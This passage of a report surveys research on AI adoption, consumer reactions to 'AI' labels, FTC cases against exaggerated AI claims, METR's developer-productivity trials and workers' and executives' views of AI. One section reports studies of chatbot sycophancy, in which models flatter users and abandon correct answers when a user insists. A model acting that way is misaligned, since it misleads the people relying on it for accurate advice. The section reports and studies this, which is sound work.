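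Apptopia's figures suggest much faster growth than Pew's. Blacker reports that 9 to 10 percent of people who have never used AI try it each month. If that rate continued for a year, about 70 percent of them would have tried it (1 − 0.905¹² ≈ 0.70). Part of the gap arises because Apptopia tracks app use, while Pew's non-users include many older people who use few apps. The monthly rate will also probably fall, since the most willing people try AI first. But Pew's figures may be too low, because people are poor at predicting what they will do when a colleague shows them something or a new button appears on their phone.

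### How far people choose to use AI

The Danish data allow a rough estimate of how much chatbot use at work depends on the employer. Where employers encouraged it, 76 percent of workers had used a chatbot and 18 percent used one daily, compared with 41 and 7 percent where they did not. If encouragement caused the whole difference, 54 percent of those who had used a chatbot in encouraging workplaces, and 39 percent of the daily users, would have done so anyway. Where the employer also provided training and a company chatbot, 28 percent used one daily, and by the same reasoning only a quarter of them would have done so without any of these measures. The real shares are likely to be higher, since enthusiastic staff probably explain some of the difference between workplaces. Even so, trying a chatbot seems to be the worker's own decision more often than using one daily.

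Outside work, most people who use a chatbot have chosen to. Almost a quarter of American adults had used ChatGPT before OpenAI advertised it on television. People have much less choice about reading AI search summaries.

Not using AI isn't always a choice. More than a third of the Danish workers who saw large savings in ChatGPT but did not plan to use it said their employer stood in the way. But even where employers encouraged chatbots, 24 percent of workers had never used one at work.

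## Does advertising a product as AI make people want it?

Anthropic's Super Bowl advertisement promoted a chatbot, which nobody would want without its AI. Many other companies use the term "AI" to sell products that people would buy anyway, such as televisions and vacuum cleaners. In a 2024 paper in the *Journal of Hospitality Marketing & Management*, Mesut Cicek, Dogan Gursoy and Lu Lu, business researchers at two American universities, tested whether the term makes people more willing to buy. They had expected that it would, Gursoy said, "because everyone is promoting AI in their products" (quoted by Landymore in *Marketing Buzz*).

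Mentioning AI in product descriptions made people less willing to buy in all eight categories of product and service covered by a survey of more than 1,000 American adults, according to Washington State University's *Using the term 'artificial intelligence' in product descriptions reduces purchase intentions*. According to Electronic Specifier's *Why does AI in product descriptions reduce purchase intentions?*, there were six experiments. In one, participants read identical descriptions of a smart television, except that half included the words "artificial intelligence". In another, according to Fortune (2024), about 200 people saw products described as either "AI-powered" or "high tech". They preferred the "high tech" versions, so a general dislike of new technology can't explain the result.

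Cicek and his colleagues think the cause is lower emotional trust. Emotional trust means feeling comfortable relying on something, as opposed to judging that it works. Mentioning AI lowered emotional trust, and people with less of it were less willing to buy. The researchers randomly assigned the wording but not the trust, so some people may have disliked the product for another reason and reported less trust as a result. Mentioning AI had a larger effect on purchases that people worry about, such as expensive electronics, medical devices and financial services, where a failure could cost money or cause injury.

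The participants only said what they would do, and they learned little from the word "AI" about what the television could do for them. Cicek advises companies to describe features and benefits and avoid buzzwords.

### When AI puts buyers off and when it doesn't

Later experiments suggest that people's reaction depends on what the AI does. Hollenbeck's *Disclosing AI Integration in Hospitality Services Can Erode Customer Trust* describes another study from Gursoy's group, in which customers trusted hotels and restaurants less when AI was involved in services built on personal contact, such as dining recommendations. The researchers contrasted these with functional services such as check-in.

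AI can also put people off a product that has no AI in it. *Understanding the influence of AI labels on consumer psychology* tested a label telling shoppers that the person modelling a product in a photo was AI-generated. The label made the photo feel eerie, and that unease carried over to the product, possibly because shoppers found it harder to imagine themselves using it.

The clearest contrary result concerns ethics. *Do Consumers Accept AIs as Moral Compliance Agents?* (2026) asked 396 people about buying from a firm that used either an AI or a person to check that it met moral standards. Purchase intentions were higher with the AI, both for products that raised few moral concerns (5.14 against 4.64) and for those that raised more (4.86 against 4.48). The difference remained after the researchers adjusted for people's existing attitudes to AI. People may expect a machine to apply rules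 more consistently than an employee who wants to please the boss, an argument that also persuaded some of Margalit and Raviv's readers.

Studies of AI-designed products also conflict. *The influence of perceived design source (AI vs. human)*, a study of Chinese consumers, lists several that found AI design made products more attractive and several that found the reverse. AI design might attract buyers partly because it is novel, since an unusual design can catch the eye of someone bored with the alternatives.

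### What happened when people bought cars

All of these experiments measured what people said they might buy, whereas Choi, Ghose and colleagues measured actual purchases in *When AI Disclosure Backfires*. They worked with a large online car marketplace in Asia, where the average car cost about $62,000, and randomly divided 152,634 users into seven groups between November 2024 and August 2025.

One group of users saw car pages without a summary of customer reviews. The other six groups saw a summary that listed either a car's strengths and weaknesses or only its strengths. The summary was labeled "AI-Generated" or "Human Editor-Generated", or had no label. The label described who had written the summary, not the car. The researchers recorded whether users asked for a dealer consultation and whether they bought a car.

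| Review summary | People | Enquiries per 100 cars viewed | Cars bought |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 21,153 | 2.49 | 60 |
| Strengths and weaknesses, no label | 21,722 | 2.51 | 70 |
| Strengths and weaknesses, human label | 21,807 | 2.41 | 97 |
| Strengths and weaknesses, AI label | 22,571 | 2.97 | 38 |
| Strengths only, no label | 21,830 | 2.70 | 85 |
| Strengths only, human label | 21,824 | 2.70 | 110 |
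| Strengths only, AI label | 21,727 | 2.47 | 87 |

When a summary gave both strengths and weaknesses, the AI label raised enquiries by 18 percent and cut purchases by about half. Had this group bought at the same rate as people who saw the unlabelled version, it would have bought

22,571 × (70 ÷ 21,722) ≈ 73 cars

instead of 38. The 35 missing sales would have been worth roughly $2.2 million. Chance alone would rarely produce a difference of more than about 20 cars between groups of this size, so the drop is probably real. The human label's gain of 27 cars over no label is closer to what chance could produce.

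Choi and colleagues think people found the AI summaries more credible because they assumed the AI had read a large number of reviews. Credible strengths made a car seem worth asking about, but when people were about to spend $62,000, credible weaknesses such as high running costs looked like problems that every owner had. In support of this, the label had stronger effects in both directions on cars with more reviews and higher ratings.

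Another possibility is that people trusted the AI summaries less. They might have contacted a dealer to have a person confirm what they had read, then bought less often because they were still uneasy. This would fit Cicek's finding about risky purchases. But distrust should also have reduced sales when the AI summary listed only strengths, and it didn't. People bought 87 cars with the AI label and 85 without one.

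The credibility explanation doesn't fit all the results either. If people believed AI more, a list of strengths with an AI label should have brought in more enquiries than the same list without one, but it brought in fewer. The evidence best supports a conclusion narrower than either explanation, that the AI label reduced sales when it was attached to bad news about an expensive product.

### Labels that vouch for an AI product

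A label can also show that someone has checked an AI system. *Beyond Black Boxes* (de Almeida, Glaum and colleagues, 2026) tested such labels in three experiments with 128, 232 and 846 people. In the first two, participants imagined applying for a job at a company that used an AI system to decide whom to interview. Some saw a label certifying that the system was trustworthy, with a note that a panel of experts had assessed it.

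The label raised people's intention to use the system by 1.1 points on a seven-point scale in the first experiment. In the second, the increase was 2.2 points, or 2.5 if the label also listed the criteria for trustworthy AI. Both experiments used convenience samples of mostly young people, many of them in Germany. The third used a sample matched to the British population by age, gender and ethnicity, and the label's effect shrank to about 0.6 points. The effect was similar for high-stakes systems that judged job applications and low-stakes ones that recommended music. Even with the label, the average intention was only 4.04, almost exactly the middle of the scale.

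The label also made people less willing to use uncertified competitors. People who had seen a certified system rated their intention to use an uncertified one at 3.03, compared with 3.32 among people who had not. De Almeida and colleagues told participants that the other system had not received a label, which most shops would not do, so the effect on real competitors may be smaller. MyJob and the other systems were also fictional, so the certificate influenced people even though no expert had checked anything. A real scheme would have to prevent companies from inventing their own certificates.

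Pfeuffer (2026), in *The Impact of AI Trustworthiness Labels on the Perception of AI Products*, tested advertising and trust labels together. She showed 100 people in Germany and Austria invented smart fridges and voice assistants. Some came with an advertising line, such as "Listens. Thinks things through." for a voice assistant, and some with a traffic-light label rating the product's trustworthiness as low, intermediate or high.

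The advertising lines did not change people's trust in the products or their intention to use them, but both rose with each step up the traffic-light rating. People also said they would pay more for products with better ratings. They rated unlabeled products about the same as products with a yellow light, which suggests that buyers who know nothing about an AI product assume it is middling. A company with a poor product therefore has little reason to adopt such a label voluntarily.

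Each person rated 16 products in a row, and the coloured lights were the most obvious difference between them, so participants could easily guess what Pfeuffer was studying. This probably made the labels' effect look larger than it would be in a shop. The advertising lines were also vague. Pfeuffer suggests testing specific claims, such as how much time a product saves, which may work better.

### Do people who know less about AI want it more?

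*Lower Artificial Intelligence Literacy Predicts Greater AI Receptivity* (Tully, Longoni and Appel, 2025) reports seven studies suggesting that people who know less about AI are keener to use it. Most people expect the opposite. In a survey also reported in the paper, all 36 senior executives questioned at a European insurance company said they would target AI products at customers who knew more about AI.

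In six of the studies, participants took a multiple-choice test about AI. In one, 234 American undergraduates said how much they would use a chatbot for four writing assignments, from not at all to submitting its work unchanged. Students with lower test scores were willing to let it do more. In another, 1,006 people matched to the US population chose between a person and an AI for tasks such as creating a recipe or thinking up a funny story. Preference for AI fell by 0.10 points on a seven-point scale for each extra correct answer on the 25-question test, or about one point for every ten.

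Tully and colleagues think this is because AI seems magical to people who don't know how it works. People with lower scores agreed more often that AI seemed like wizardry, and in a further study they reported more awe. But they rated AI as less capable than others did and were more afraid of its effect on humanity. According to Futurism's *Mirror World*, Appel told the *Wall Street Journal* that "understanding that AI is just pattern-matching can strip away the emotional experience".

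If seeing AI as magical causes the pattern, the pattern should disappear for tasks that nobody finds magical. In the last study, the researchers randomly gave 1,006 people either tasks that seem to need human qualities, such as emotions or a sense of humour, or tasks that don't. People who knew less about AI preferred it more for the first kind of task, but the relationship reversed for the second. This supports the explanation better than the answers about wizardry do, because people who like AI for some other reason might also call it magical.

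Inouzhe Valdes (2026), in *AI Receptivity or AI Adoption Breadth?*, challenges the study in which Tully and colleagues asked 401 workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk how often they used five kinds of AI tool and averaged the answers. Inouzhe Valdes separated writing assistants from the other four kinds. About two thirds of the workers had used a writing assistant such as ChatGPT, and people who knew less about AI were barely more likely to have done so. The link between knowing less about AI and using it more came mainly from image generators, scheduling tools, website designers and health apps, each of which 65 to 78 percent of the workers had never used. Across these four kinds, the odds of having tried a given tool were about a third lower for someone one standard deviation higher in AI knowledge.

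The link for writing assistants became clearer with a different set of adjustments, so Inouzhe Valdes does not claim that it is zero. But the data mainly show that people who know less have tried a wider range of AI products, and provide little evidence on whether they use them more.

Careless answers could also produce this pattern. Someone clicking at random on a five-point scale would choose "never" only one time in five, so they would have an 80 percent chance of appearing to have used any given tool. That is close to the real figure for ChatGPT-style tools but far above the real figures for the others. The same person would do badly on the knowledge test, so random clicking would link low knowledge to the use of rare tools. However, the workers had to pass an attention check, and Tully and colleagues found their main result in another study after removing inattentive people, so carelessness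 could explain only part of the link.

Surveys of actual use show the opposite pattern. In Pew Research Center's early 2025 survey, about half of American adults with a bachelor's degree had used ChatGPT, compared with 18 percent of those with a high school education or less. Education and knowledge of AI are different things, but in Tully and colleagues' data, people with more general knowledge also knew more about AI. Graduates are more likely to have office jobs that involve a lot of writing and employers who encourage chatbot use, which could easily outweigh any loss of wonder at AI. People may also prefer the idea of an AI writing a funny story without ever asking one to.

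Na, Liu and Yan (2026), in *A double-edged impact of AI literacy*, surveyed 441 consumers and found that those who knew more about AI were more willing to use companion chatbots and medical AI. They thought AI did more good for society, which made them keener on chatbots, and their view of its risks only slightly offset this. Pfeuffer also found that people with more AI literacy rated unlabelled AI products higher, but she measured literacy by asking people to judge their own skills. People who enjoy using AI may overrate how well they understand it, which could produce a positive link even if a test like Tully and colleagues' would find a negative one.

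### When the claims are false

Tully and colleagues suggest that companies should emphasise the magic of AI to customers who know little about it. The American Marketing Association's *Those Who Know Less About AI Are More Likely to Adopt It* (2025) warns that this could lead people to overestimate what a product can do. *AI Washing Inflates Expected Performance but Not Interaction Outcomes* (2026) found such overestimation in an experiment on pointing at targets, a standard way to measure how well people work with a device. People expected to do better when the researchers described the system as "AI-assisted", but they did no better.

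Customers may not punish false claims to use AI even when they find out. *AI-washing* (2025) told about 400 people whether a firm said it used AI and whether it really did. A firm that denied using AI but did use it was rated much lower than one that truthfully said it used none (2.12 against 3.39). Firms that falsely claimed to use AI suffered no significant penalty. If buyers mind hidden AI more than invented AI, companies have little commercial reason not to exaggerate, and discouraging them falls to regulators.

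In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) is the main enforcer of the law against deceptive advertising. In September 2024 it announced a group of AI cases called Operation AI Comply, and it has brought more since. The table lists four settlements over exaggerated claims.

| Company | What it claimed | What the FTC alleged | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| DoNotPay, 2024 | Its "robot lawyer" could replace a human one | The company had not tested whether it performed as well as a lawyer | $193,000 and a notice to past subscribers |
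| Evolv, 2024 | Its AI scanners detected weapons and ignored harmless items | They missed weapons, including a knife later used in a school stabbing | Some schools could cancel their contracts |
| accessiBe, 2025 | Its AI tool made any website meet standards for disabled users | It did not | $1 million |
| Workado, 2025 | Its detector identified AI-written text with 98 percent accuracy | It was right 53 percent of the time on general text | An order to stop making unsupported claims |

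The penalties are small partly because the FTC generally cannot fine a company for a first deceptive claim. It can negotiate a payment and an order, and a company that breaks the order can be fined more than $50,000 per violation. Larger sums are at stake when companies use AI claims to sell business opportunities. In a case against Ascend Ecom, which promised income from online shops run with AI tools, the FTC alleged that customers had lost at least $25 million. Securities regulators handle AI claims that mislead shareholders.

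The FTC's cases concern specific promises that the agency could check. The claim that a television is "AI-powered" is much harder to challenge, because almost any software might qualify. *AI Washing Inflates Expected Performance but Not Interaction Outcomes* suggests that consumer authorities could require independent benchmarks to support AI claims, which would at least show buyers how a product differs from its advertising.

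### Why people may use AI but avoid the label

Far more Americans use chatbots than feel excited about AI. People can want a letter written without liking AI in general. The professionals in Noy and Zhang's study had seen what ChatGPT could do for them, but Cicek's participants read the word "AI" beside a television that did nothing new, so the word could only remind them of how they already felt about the technology. A description such as "removes background noise from your calls" gives people a reason to want a product, whether or not it mentions AI. To separate the effect of the feature from the effect of the word, researchers would need to vary them independently.

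Stated intentions can also mislead because people don't have to act on them. An enquiry to a car dealer takes a little time, but a marketplace that measured only enquiries would have judged the AI label on its balanced summaries a success. Experiments with fictional advertisements don't measure even enquiries.

They also measure the average person, while sales depend on the few who buy. Only about one in 280 people in the car experiment did. In an invented example, 100 shoppers rate their interest in a television from 1 to 7, and only those who answer 7 buy it. Without an AI label, 98 answer 4 and two answer 7, so the average is 4.06. With the label, 95 are put off and answer 3, but five who love novelty answer 7. The average falls to 3.20 while sales rise from two to five. Cicek, Gursoy and Lu's experiments can't show whether anything similar happens in shops, because they measured intentions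 and not sales.

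## Can users tell whether AI helps them?

An advertisement can raise people's expectations of an AI tool, and using the tool should correct those expectations if it does less than promised. This works only if users can judge how much the tool helps. They can easily see that a chatbot has failed to open a file, but it is harder to tell whether it saved them time, because people usually do a task only once and never find out how long it would have taken without the chatbot.

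### Developers who thought AI had sped them up

METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, tested whether experienced software developers could tell if AI helped them. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports the study of 16 developers who worked on large open-source projects, whose code anyone can read and help improve. The projects averaged more than a million lines of code, and the developers had worked on theirs for an average of five years. METR paid them $150 an hour.

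Each developer listed real tasks the project needed, such as bug fixes, and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. The researchers then randomly decided whether AI was allowed for each task. The 246 tasks took about two hours each. When AI was allowed, developers could use any tool or none, and they mostly chose Cursor Pro, a code editor with built-in AI, with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet models. They recorded their screens and reported how long each task took, including time spent on changes a reviewer asked for.

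| Source of the figure | Effect of allowing AI on time per job |
|---|---|
| Forecast by economists | 39% less |
| Forecast by machine learning experts | 38% less |
| Developers' forecast beforehand | 24% less |
| Developers' estimate afterwards | 20% less |
| Measured result | 19% more |

After the trial, developers believed that a job taking 100 minutes without AI took them 80 minutes with it, but it actually took 119. Their forecast before the trial was 43 percentage points away from the measured result, and their estimate afterwards was still 39 points away, so taking part corrected less than a tenth of the error.

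The measured times came from the developers' own notes, so they seem to have known how long each job took and still misjudged the comparison. Chance differences between jobs make such a comparison hard. Each developer did about 15 jobs, or roughly eight with AI and eight without. Suppose that the length of a job typically differs from the average by 60 percent (an invented figure). The typical chance difference between the averages of two sets of eight jobs is then

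0.6 × √(1/8 + 1/8) = 0.30

or 30 percent of the time an average job takes. A developer could hardly notice a 19 percent slowdown among differences that large, and might go by how the work felt instead.

The 19 percent slowdown is uncertain, with a plausible range of 2 to 39 percent, and it was measured in an unusual setting. The developers knew their projects very well, the projects had strict standards, and only 44 percent of the developers had used Cursor before. The tools dated from February to June 2025, and Becker and colleagues warned that later models might well speed up the same people. Developers may keep misjudging AI's effect on their speed even if newer tools no longer slow them down, although a larger effect in either direction would be easier to notice.

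### When developers would not work without AI

METR began a second trial in August 2025 with newer tools, including agents such as Claude Code that carry out a series of steps by themselves. *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026) reports data from 57 developers and more than 800 jobs. Allowing AI cut the time per job by an estimated 18 percent for the ten developers who had also been in the first trial (with a range from 38 percent less to 9 percent more) and by an estimated 4 percent for the 47 new recruits (with a range from 15 percent less to 9 percent more).

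The researchers consider these estimates unreliable and probably too low. More developers than before refused to take part because they did not want to do half their work without AI. Among those who did take part, 30 to 50 percent said they held back some tasks for the same reason. One compared working without AI to crossing a city on foot after getting used to taking an Uber. Another never finished any of the tasks assigned to be done without AI. METR had also cut the pay to $50 an hour, which probably made developers less willing to work without AI.

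An invented example shows how holding back jobs distorts the result. A developer has ten jobs of equal length. AI would cut the time by 10 percent on seven of them and by 60 percent on the other three, so the average saving is

(7 × 10 + 3 × 60) ÷ 10 = 25 percent

If she submits only the first seven because she can't face doing the others by hand, the researchers will measure a 10 percent saving.

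Even time became hard to measure, because developers often did something else while they waited for an agent. Some found it difficult to say how long each job had taken them.

People who refuse to work without AI value it, but perhaps for reasons other than speed, such as finding the work less tiring. The developers in the first trial were also confident that AI saved time. Becker and colleagues still think, based mainly on talking to participants, that AI was probably speeding developers up by early 2026.

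Technical workers report large gains from AI. METR (2026) surveyed 349 of them between February and April, including engineers, researchers and company founders. The median respondent said AI made their work three times as fast but only 1.4 to 2 times as valuable, depending on the question. Speed can increase more than value because AI makes it easy to do things that matter little, such as building an interactive chart that nobody needed.

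Even the lower figures may be too high. METR's own staff, who knew about the 2025 trial, reported the smallest gains of any group in the survey. The researchers also looked closely at seven people who claimed at least a tenfold gain on two or more questions. They could see finished work from two of them and judged that both had overstated the gain. Only about 2 percent of the people METR emailed replied, and those who did may have been unusually keen on AI. The researchers knew of only one study, their own 2025 trial, that had collected both reported and measured gains from the same people.

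METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) gets around the refusals by giving everyone an AI and varying which one, so nobody has to give up AI. Participants had eight hours to make the same program run faster, using either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Claude Fable 5. Those with Fable 5 matched the other group's eight-hour result after about 4.4 hours, making them about 1.8 times as fast (8 ÷ 4.4). This design measures the gain from one model to the next, not the gain from using AI at all.

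### Help from an AI that did not exist

Patients sometimes feel better after taking a placebo, a pill with no active ingredient, because they expect it to work. Researchers can create the same situation with AI by telling people that an AI is helping them when there is none.

In *The Placebo Effect of Artificial Intelligence in Human-Computer Interaction* (2022), Thomas Kosch and colleagues told some participants that an AI would study them through their webcam and choose word puzzles of a suitable difficulty. People who expected this help rated their own performance higher than people who expected none. But the researchers found no difference in the number of errors people made in either of the two experiments.

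Kloft, Welsch and colleagues tested whether describing the AI negatively would remove the effect (*AI enhances our performance, I have no doubt*, 2023). Their 66 participants had to identify letters that flashed on a screen for a twentieth of a second. For half of the 400 rounds, an AI supposedly adjusted the pace to their stress levels, measured by electrodes on their fingers. The researchers told one group that the AI improved performance, and the other that it worsened performance and raised stress.

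Both groups expected to do better with the AI. On a scale where 50 meant no difference in speed and 100 meant much faster, participants' average rating was 62 for how they expected to do before the task and 55 for how they judged they had done after it. They were about 1 percent faster when they thought the AI was on (604 milliseconds against 611) and slightly more accurate (90.1 percent against 89.4). In a follow-up, 95 people online read only the negative description and still expected the AI to help. Those who first had to show they understood the description were less optimistic, but still expected to be faster.

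In the pointing experiment in *AI Washing Inflates Expected Performance but Not Interaction Outcomes*, 28 students, most of them in technical subjects, used an ordinary office mouse. To make the AI believable, the researchers staged a small error while "connecting" to it and, in one condition, had students rest a hand on a fake sensor. Expected performance rose from 3.6 to about 5.6 on a seven-point scale. After using the mouse, the students did not rate the task as reliably easier or the mouse as reliably better, and their speed and accuracy did not change. Yet none of them suspected a trick, and most told an interviewer that they had noticed some help from the AI. Some called the mouse "smoother" or "faster".

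| Experiment | Expected to do better | Thought afterwards that it had helped | Measured performance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word puzzles | Yes | Yes | No difference |
| Letters | Yes | Yes, but less than they had expected | About 1% faster |
| Mouse | Yes | In interviews, but not in questionnaires | No difference |

The rise in expectations has replicated well, but the effect on what people believe after use has replicated only in part. Some studies find no effect on performance, and the rest find a tiny one. The mouse paper reviews other research in which players felt more immersed in a game after hearing that it used AI, while several productivity studies found no change on standard questionnaires. Perhaps people hold on to their expectations more easily when judging their enjoyment than when they can see whether they hit a target. The mouse experiment had few participants, though, so it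 could have missed a small effect.

These experiments suggest that falsely claiming a product uses AI soon stops influencing people when the task is simple and they can see the result. The claim stopped affecting the students' ratings after they had used the mouse for only a few minutes.

### Why agreeable answers feel better

Chatbots tend to agree with users, praise their ideas and give way when challenged, a tendency researchers call sycophancy. This is partly because companies train their models to produce answers that people rate highly, and people like being agreed with. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, then the default model for many ChatGPT users, because it flattered people too much. OpenAI blamed a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

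Users often can't tell whether an answer is correct, because they didn't already know it when they asked. They notice at once whether it is friendly and agrees with them, so agreeable answers can raise satisfaction without being more accurate.

In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, Naveed and Fain (2026) compared four versions of OpenAI's GPT-5.4-mini. They told one version to put accuracy before agreement while remaining respectful, told two others to be mildly or strongly agreeable, and gave the fourth no special instructions. All four did about equally well on a test of general knowledge, but they differed when a simulated user kept insisting on a wrong answer.

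| Version of the model | Right answers after the user insisted | Discussions that left people less confident of their opinion | Improvement in email score (0–5 scale) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy first | 82% | 14% | 0.34 |
| No special instructions | 60% | 4% | 0.29 |
| Mildly agreeable | 45% | 7% | 0.32 |
| Strongly agreeable | 9% | 10% | 0.24 |

The last two columns come from experiments with people. In the first, 200 Americans each discussed three policy questions, such as whether a four-day working week should be standard, with one version of the model. They rated the accuracy-first version lowest. Its average satisfaction score was 3.8 out of 5, compared with 4.4 for the version without special instructions, and it also scored lower for respect and trust. In the second experiment, 198 people each wrote two emails, such as a complaint about noisy neighbours, and revised them after feedback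 from the model. The emails improved by about the same amount whichever version people used.

Naveed and Fain's participants did not necessarily prefer wrong answers. The researchers measured accuracy on test questions but satisfaction in conversations, so participants may never have seen the accurate version get something right that another version got wrong. The instructions also changed the model's tone, and people may have disliked how it disagreed rather than the disagreement itself. Making the model more agreeable than usual did not raise its ratings, perhaps because the ordinary version already agreed with users' stated views more than 70 percent of the time.

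In a smaller experiment, *Invisible Saboteurs*, Bo, Kazemitabaar and colleagues (2025) asked 24 students who were new to machine learning to fix two faulty programs, each with a different chatbot. One chatbot went along with the students' mistaken ideas and the other corrected them. The students did worse with the agreeable chatbot, but they rated the two as equally helpful and reliable, and 71 percent noticed no difference between them.

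Other experiments found that people prefer flattery. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), participants rated flattering answers about 9 percent higher in quality than other answers. Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, ran five studies with 3,075 people and found that most chose a flattering AI when they had a choice of styles, because it made them feel understood and not for the quality of its advice. Satisfied users may thus be right about how a conversation made them feel, but their satisfaction is poor evidence that the advice was good.

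### Where users' judgements hold up

Users judge AI's effect more accurately when it is large or when they have evidence beyond their own impressions. The Danish chatbot users in Humlum and Vestergaard's study correctly judged the effect on their pay, since they knew what they earned. The professionals in Noy and Zhang's study found ChatGPT useful for writing, and it did make them much faster. Participants in Kloft and colleagues' study overestimated the imaginary AI, but trying it made their judgement of its speed more accurate.

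Records of developers' work also support part of what developers say about newer tools. Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, analysed 300 million events, such as code changes and calendar entries, at 718 firms. The firms adopted AI at different times, so the economists could compare changes at early adopters with those at firms that had not yet started. Both coding assistants and agents raised developers' coding productivity, but the firms' software output did not rise as much. When developers used agents, their colleagues took longer to review the code and asked for changes more often.

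*Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of research on writing software with AI, describes a similar pattern in the analytics company Faros AI's records, which covered 22,000 developers by May 2026. Individual developers were still getting more done, but review times, bugs and incidents after code changes had grown several times faster than their output.

A developer can therefore be right that AI speeds up her coding but wrong that it speeds up the project. She sees her code appear faster, but she doesn't see the extra hour a colleague spends checking it. She can reliably judge her own part of the work from experience, but she would have to ask her colleague about the rest.

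### What users said about themselves in 2026

Gallup's surveys suggest that American employees make some of these distinctions. Kemp (2026), in *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work*, reports that frequent users say they have spent less time searching and writing since they began using AI, but most say the mental effort and amount of collaboration in their work have not changed. According to Gallup's *AI and Workplace Productivity*, AI appears to help with individual tasks more than with how whole workplaces run.

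*AI Benefits at Work Unevenly Distributed* (Jones, 2026) found that employees who use AI report gains in speed and creativity, but were also more likely to have good jobs already, so some of their satisfaction may come from the job. *AI and Time at Work* (Lazer, Uslu and colleagues, 2026) found that a third of workers use AI at least monthly and say it saves them an hour or more a week, and that reported savings rise with seniority.

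In May 2026, the Imagining the Digital Future Center at Elon University asked a nationally representative sample of 1,505 American adults about their habits and feelings (Rainie and Anderson, 2026, *Human Purpose in Peril*). The 1,163 who used large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, were much more likely to say that AI had improved their abilities than that it had harmed them.

| Effect of using AI on | Improved | Worsened |
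|---|---|---|
| Motivation to learn new skills | 52% | 5% |
| Written communication | 49% | 6% |
| Creativity | 45% | 8% |
| Critical thinking | 42% | 8% |
| Decision-making | 39% | 6% |

Yet 51 percent of the same users said they felt lazy, or like they were taking shortcuts, at least some of the time when they used a chatbot. Thirty-nine percent said they were becoming too dependent on chatbots for answers instead of thinking for themselves, and 22 percent had felt manipulated. These answers don't necessarily contradict the table. The 42 percent whose thinking improved and the 39 percent who felt too dependent could be entirely different people, since they add up to less than 100 percent. Someone could also feel lazy about writing emails and still learn a lot from asking questions.

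Users probably judge their own habits better than their own critical thinking. They can notice that they asked a chatbot to write a birthday message, but they rarely take a test that would show whether they reason better than they did a year ago. Adults in the survey as a whole were much more pessimistic about other people's thinking, and 55 percent were not confident that people would keep their ability to think critically. Other surveys show a similar gap between personal and societal views, and here too people may be overrating themselves or underrating everyone else.

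Sixty-six percent of users said they compared a chatbot's answers with other sources, 46 percent compared several models, and 51 percent had abandoned a chatbot because it performed badly. Experience therefore corrects some false expectations, but only when people notice the mistakes, which is less likely if they don't check the answers.

### Which tasks give clear feedback

Users can reliably judge from experience whether AI helps them when they soon find out if its results are right, without relying on the AI to tell them. The examples below apply this to common uses.

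| Task | What the user soon finds out | What often stays hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Writing a spreadsheet formula | Whether it gives the right total for numbers the user has already added up | Errors in unusual cases |
| Fixing a bug | Whether the program now runs | Later faults, and the reviewer's extra time |
| Drafting a routine email | Whether it says what the user meant | Whether the user's own draft would have worked as well |
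| Looking up an unfamiliar fact | Whether the answer sounds plausible | Whether it is true, unless the user checks |
| Getting advice about health, money or a quarrel | Whether the advice is reassuring | Whether different advice would have turned out better |

Gallup found that the two most common uses of AI at work are writing and editing (51 percent of employees who use AI) and search or research (49 percent). Writers can read a draft and see whether it suits them, but people who search for something they don't know have to check the answer elsewhere.

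Knowing a subject helps people judge what AI tells them about it. An experienced accountant will spot a tax rule that a chatbot has invented, while the students in Bo and colleagues' experiment could not recognise bad advice about machine learning. But the developers in METR's first trial were experts who could tell good code from bad, and they still misjudged how AI affected the time they took. Someone who wants to know whether AI saves time has to record how long tasks take, preferably tossing a coin before each one to decide whether to use AI.

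Even then, only large savings show up quickly. If tasks vary as much as in the earlier example, a person would need to do about 70 with AI and 70 without for a 20 percent saving to be twice the difference that chance typically produces. For a 50 percent saving, about a dozen of each would be enough.

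## Why do executives and workers judge AI at work differently?

People find it hard to tell how much time AI saves them, and executives have to judge how much it helps a whole company. Executives' views often differ from their employees', but which group is more positive depends on the question.

Asana, which sells software for organising teamwork, surveyed 1,000 Australians about how well their organisations were using AI. *Australian executives & workers split on AI progress* (Lagonsin, 2026) reports that organisations scored 75.2 out of 100 based on executives' answers and 58.2 based on workers' answers. The gap was about 12 points in organisations with fewer than 1,000 employees and about 23 points in larger ones. Sixty-one percent of executives said that leaders had full visibility into how teams used AI, compared with 36 percent of workers.

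Asana has a commercial interest in this result, because companies that worry about badly coordinated AI are potential customers. It also recruited the 300 executives and 700 workers separately, so the scores don't compare people in the same organisations. If the executives worked for more advanced firms, the scores would differ even if everyone described their own workplace accurately.

### What executives report to central banks

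*Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, the United Kingdom, Germany and Australia between November 2025 and January 2026. Central banks ran the surveys in the first three countries, and Macquarie University ran the Australian one. The American and British organisers phone people to confirm their position before admitting them to the survey, and don't pay them. Paid online surveys aimed at executives can attract impostors, who made up as many as 80 percent of respondents in one estimate the researchers cite. Asana's survey used a commercial panel, where impostors are harder to rule out.

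Sixty-nine percent of the firms used some form of AI, ranging from 78 percent in the United States to 59 percent in Australia. But 89 percent of executives said AI had not affected their firm's productivity, measured as sales per employee, over the past three years, and more than 90 percent said it had not affected the number of employees. Since at most 11 percent reported a productivity effect, more than eight in ten of the firms using AI reported none.

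The researchers asked about 3,000 American employees the same questions. The table shows the average effect each group expected AI to have at their own firm over the next three years.

| Expected effect | Executives, all four countries | Executives, US | Employees, US |
|---|---|---|---|
| Productivity | +1.4% | +2.3% | +0.9% |
| Number of employees | −0.7% | −1.2% | +0.5% |

In a company of 1,000 people, the American executives' average forecast means 12 fewer jobs and the employees' means five more. The averages hide a lot of executives who expect nothing to happen. People chose from five answers, and the researchers counted a change of more than 5 percent as 7.5 and a smaller one as 2.5. Across the four countries, 25 percent of executives expected a small rise in productivity, 12 percent a large one and 60 percent no change, so the average is roughly

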